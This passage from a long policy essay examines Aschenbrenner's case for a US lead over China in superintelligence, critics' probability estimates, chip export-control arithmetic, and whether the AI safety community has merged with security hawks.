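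This is the best reply to critics who call him reckless, though it also makes his plan depend heavily on how China responds. America gets its margin if Beijing does little, but if Beijing mobilises, the plan may produce the close race that he considers the worst way to build superintelligence. He answers that China will mobilise anyway, so holding back would only give up the lead. Mowshowitz was unsure whether nationalisation really is the only way to avoid a race: "I don't know. This is the question."

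Ordinary safety measures don't need a lead of this size. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that their effect on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain. But Aschenbrenner wants the lead to allow a six-month halt in the middle of an intelligence explosion, which would need a large one.

His other reply to critics is that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. *China won't win the AI race* gives a version of this argument in which racing can be justified if coordination fails, even without a decisive advantage, because a gradual economic and military edge would also spread authoritarian rule. The paper calls the reasoning sloppy and criticizes people who use it for showing too little regret. It also asks whether the world would become any less authoritarian if someone other than the CCP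 won. The argument is a good reason to keep China from a monopoly on superintelligence, but a weaker reason to support an American one, which would need safeguards that nobody has yet designed.

Mowshowitz's 2024 estimates fall between Aschenbrenner's position and that of the critics who reject the race altogether. He warned that they were tentative.

| Claim | Mowshowitz's estimate |
|---|---|
| China or another country becomes a serious rival, unless America chooses to stop for years | 50% |
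| A Chinese victory would be dystopian where an American one would not | 25% |
| America is the more responsible of the two on alignment | 70% |
| The difference is big enough for America to count as plausibly responsible | 30% |
| People solve alignment in time, given several years' lead and large resources | 40% |
| People solve it in time, given little time and no answer beforehand | 10% |

The last two rows help Aschenbrenner's case, since Mowshowitz estimates that a lead of several years would quadruple the chance of success, to 40%. Mowshowitz still isn't persuaded, because failure would remain more likely than success, and he fears a Chinese victory less than an outcome in which everyone loses. A nine-month lead is also well short of the several years his estimate assumes, and trying to extend it could set off a Chinese effort that shortens it.

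## The claim that AI safety merged with security hawks

Aschenbrenner wants a large American lead partly for the sake of alignment, so his plan can appeal both to people who fear AI and to people who fear China. Some critics think these two groups have effectively merged. No known dated post by Teortaxes makes that accusation in full. The closest is his profile text from October 2026, where he complains about "ape power centralization". That complaint would cover anyone who helps a single government take control of AI, even for safety's sake, but any more specific version of his view is a reconstruction.

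"Merged" could mean that AI safety advocates and security hawks share people and money, that they support the same policies, or that both want America to dominate. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a researcher can take a job at a defence think tank without becoming a hawk, and people can support tighter security at AI labs without wanting America to dominate.

### People and money

Aschenbrenner came from the AI safety community. Before joining OpenAI's Superalignment team, he worked at the FTX Future Fund, which the founders of the crypto exchange FTX used to support effective altruist causes. In the essays, he thanks Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work.

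AI safety's links to Washington predate Aschenbrenner's essays. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) argues from public documents that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future and overlap heavily with effective altruists, played a key role in the chip controls of October 2022. Transformer, drawing on reporting by WIRED, also traces the controls to a small group, several of whom had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford.

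Open Philanthropy funded CSET, the think tank RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), which relays a Politico investigation, reports that RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, could spend both grants at his discretion. In September he also joined the trust that helps govern Anthropic.

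The RAND grants can't have paid for the chip controls, because they came at least six months later, and biosecurity has no necessary connection with China. But AI safety and the security hawks do overlap in people and money, which hardly anyone disputes.

These people's views on China are less clear. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, one commenter passed on rumours that key figures in AI policy "basically agreed with the China part" of the essays, and gave the rumours even odds of being true. Another remembered CSET under Matheny as strongly against escalation, and said its researchers debunked inflated claims about Chinese AI because they feared that false alarm would feed an arms race. A third replied that export controls were a central example of hawkishness.

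### Chips, secrecy and open weights

Scott Alexander's November 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay argues that safety rules would barely affect the race, and explains why a safety advocate might care about chips. He starts from a tenfold American lead in computing power, worth one to two years. He estimates that the evaluators METR and Apollo Research spend about $5 million and $15 million a year on the kind of testing safety bills would require, and allows $25 million for a big lab to do the same. He guesses that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, a thousand times as much. People at the labs told him that delay and complexity would bring the real cost of the rules to about 1% of the training cost. He adds another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits, which reduces the lead from 10 times to 9.8 times.

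Chip sales would make a far bigger difference. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if smuggling stopped and 10 times as much if it continued. If Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips, the ratio could fall to 1.7. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a 2% cost and a fall from 31 to 1.7 correspond to

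$$\frac{\log_{10}1.02}{0.5}\approx 0.017\text{ years},\qquad \frac{\log_{10}(31/1.7)}{0.5}\approx 2.5\text{ years}.$$

America lost about six days to the safety rules and two and a half years to the chip sales. The second figure is too high because the ratios cover only one year's new chips and leave out older ones, which still count, but no plausible correction would eliminate the gap.

Rohit Krishnan accepts most of Alexander's points but rejects the conclusion. Krishnan's main objection, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, is that Alexander counts only direct costs. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks the department strains the business far more than that share suggests. He also expects rules to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the September 11 attacks.

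Alexander anticipates some of this. He imagines being wrong by a factor of ten, with ten rules that each add 10% to costs, and admits that together they might change the outcome of a close race. The rules would multiply costs by $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, which at the same growth rate is a delay of ten months, longer than the nine months by which Chinese models may now trail. Krishnan is therefore right to worry about where regulation could lead, but his argument is much weaker against the modest bills Alexander was defending.

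The two agree about chips. Krishnan, who distrusts most safety regulation, calls chip embargoes "probably good". Support for the controls was broad in 2025. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI strategy that March, no major tech company suggested giving China access to leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). When the administration later changed course, security experts and officials from Trump's first term attacked the decision. A safety advocate who favours chip controls therefore holds a widely shared position, and may have different reasons from the hawks. Alexander mentions tags that would let governments track where chips are, which would make smuggling harder and also help to monitor an international pause.

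People who disagree about almost everything else have come to support secrecy at the AI labs. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, rejected outright the race Aschenbrenner proposed. But he agreed that AI developers needed to make the protection and "closure" of their intellectual property a top priority.

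Keeping models closed is also the issue on which the safety community most directly opposes Teortaxes, who champions open ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who rejects the race too, said he could not see why the idea of beating China through open models wasn't "Obvious Nonsense", since China can copy whatever America publishes. However, the main safety argument for restricting open weights concerns terrorists and other rogue users, and it would apply even if China had no AI industry. The safety community and security hawks support many of the same policies, most clearly on chips and security, but that alone doesn't show that they have the same goals.

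### American dominance as an aim

The best evidence of a shared aim comes from Anthropic, the leading lab most closely associated with AI safety. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for well-enforced controls on chips. He writes that if China can't get millions of them, there will be, at least temporarily, a "unipolar world" in which only the US and its allies have the most capable models. He thinks this lead might then last, because AI can help build better AI.

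Amodei had already described an "entente strategy" in 2024, which he credited to a draft from RAND. As Transformer summarises it, allied countries would build AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian states could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a superior military. This is very close to Aschenbrenner's plan to negotiate from strength. Like his plan, it includes allies. It also treats a long-lasting lead as desirable in itself, apart from any extra time it gives safety researchers. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors.

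Alexander similarly says that safety advocates in general "actually want to win the race with China", because anyone who appreciates what superintelligence could do will be reluctant to see a dictator get it. That may be true of many of them, but someone can want China to lose and still want nobody to race. In a discussion of the essays, one self-described hawk shared much of Aschenbrenner's picture of the future but wanted nobody to build AGI, arguing that America couldn't trust it enough to use it safely.

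Others use the language of the race to persuade people who already believe in it. Mowshowitz wrote in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025), a defence of chip controls, that a government that puts winning the race first should at least try to win it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised this as a common mistake in the safety community. A defender replied that Mowshowitz was arguing from a premise he doesn't hold to persuade readers who do hold it. The reply is logically sound, but an official could easily accept the premise along with the conclusion.

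Several prominent safety figures rejected Aschenbrenner's aim when the essays appeared. Bensinger wanted the US to lead an international alliance to prohibit smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. As a first step, he proposed confining frontier development to a few monitored computing clusters, with the same terms for every signatory and no exceptions for governments. The Project would be such an exception. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, thought much of Aschenbrenner's analysis was quite good, but called racing China to AGI "one of the literally worst things someone could try to achieve".

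Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that Aschenbrenner was "not of my people" is weaker evidence than it sounds. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made it in April 2024, before the essays came out, when people were blaming him for Aschenbrenner's alleged leak at OpenAI. In the same post he called Aschenbrenner a political opponent "within EA" (effective altruism), which places Aschenbrenner in the wider community. According to Bensinger, the two had clashed because Yudkowsky refused to defer to people at Open Philanthropy who thought AGI was further away.

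*Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a lasting split. One camp thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants its own company or country to build it first, while the other opposes racing at all. Members of both camps, including Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, but a 2025 statement against building superintelligence divided them. The racing camp has power out of proportion to its numbers because it includes people who run leading labs. Judging by Amodei's essays, part of that camp wants a lasting American lead, which the other camp clearly does not want.

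Outside critics tend to see only one of the camps. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses the movement's think tanks of pushing a hawkish agenda on the Biden White House, while Erwin, in *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, compares the movement to hippies who wanted to destroy America's own nuclear weapons. Members of the movement have also complained of hawkishness. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* grew out of an email to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, objecting that the China coverage in its August 2023 newsletter encouraged readers to think in terms of conflict. Futerman's *Against Aschenbrenner* appeared on the same forum.

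### The argument over blame

In November 2024, the US-China commission recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, and the community argued about its own responsibility. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI* wrote, "We were totally careless and self aggrandizing." Another thought the recommendations were very bad but didn't feel responsible for them.

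The argument for blaming the safety movement was mainly about the ideas it had spread. One participant argued that the movement had told people for years that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so it was predictable that some of them would ignore the warnings and try to build it first. Someone replied by asking what the alternative was: "Should I lie to people?" They added that much of the movement had advised against talking publicly about how powerful AI could become.

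Others argued about Aschenbrenner himself. One side doubted he would have written the essays without the community and its mentors. The other side accepted this but said that blaming them for the essays was like blaming the physicists of the 1930s for the atomic bomb, and doubted that his mentors had hoped for an arms race. Teaching or funding someone is poor evidence that you agree with what he later writes.

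Export controls are harder to disown, because members of the community deliberately worked for them. One commenter called the controls a declaration of hostility and said that nobody who wanted to prevent an arms race could have picked a worse policy. Another, who had opposed the work at the time, said that seeing effective altruists celebrate it as a great success made the movement's future policy work seem more likely to do harm than good. These comments show that support for the controls was never unanimous, and confirm that influential members considered the controls an achievement.

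### The industry's use of the race

Technology companies had their own reasons to talk about a race, and they were doing so years before the RAND grants and Aschenbrenner's essays. In 2017, according to Transformer, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

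Companies later used the story against the safety community. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman later launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China win. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) likewise describes the race as a way to avoid regulation, whereas the magazine's earlier articles had blamed longtermists and effective altruists. Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy, would presumably prefer that companies be blamed, but the publication discloses the funding and describes the foundation's part in spreading the idea.

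Chip sales are a useful test of these motives. Someone who sincerely believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world should want to keep chips from China even when that costs American companies money. Nvidia, which would lose the sales, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology, so it seems to care about the race only when it doesn't hurt its business. David Sacks, as Donald Trump's AI adviser, cited DeepSeek's R1 as a reason to scrap AI regulation, but he also wanted Chinese AI to run on American chips.

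Lobbying therefore explains much of the race story's popularity and nearly all of its use in arguing against safety rules. But it doesn't explain the 2022 chip controls, which cost a powerful American industry sales and which people from safety circles helped bring about.

The alliance behind those controls has since weakened. Several of Trump's officials don't believe AGI is close, which removes the main reason for cutting off China's supply of chips. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, an essay on the newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes a "mindmeld" that was very important to American policy and was already visibly breaking down. Anthropic's treatment also suggests that security hawks don't regard the lab as an ally. By 2026 the Pentagon was punishing it as a supply-chain risk, and Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) links the company's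 warnings about dangerous AI to restrictions on exporting its own models.

"Merger" is therefore too strong a word for a coalition over chips and security in which only part of the safety community also wanted American dominance. But a coalition may be enough to justify the complaint in Teortaxes' profile, because chip controls concentrate computing power in America and its allies whether their supporters want dominance or a worldwide pause. Bensinger's plan would at least apply the same limits to every government that signed, while America's controls restrict China and leave American labs free to race.
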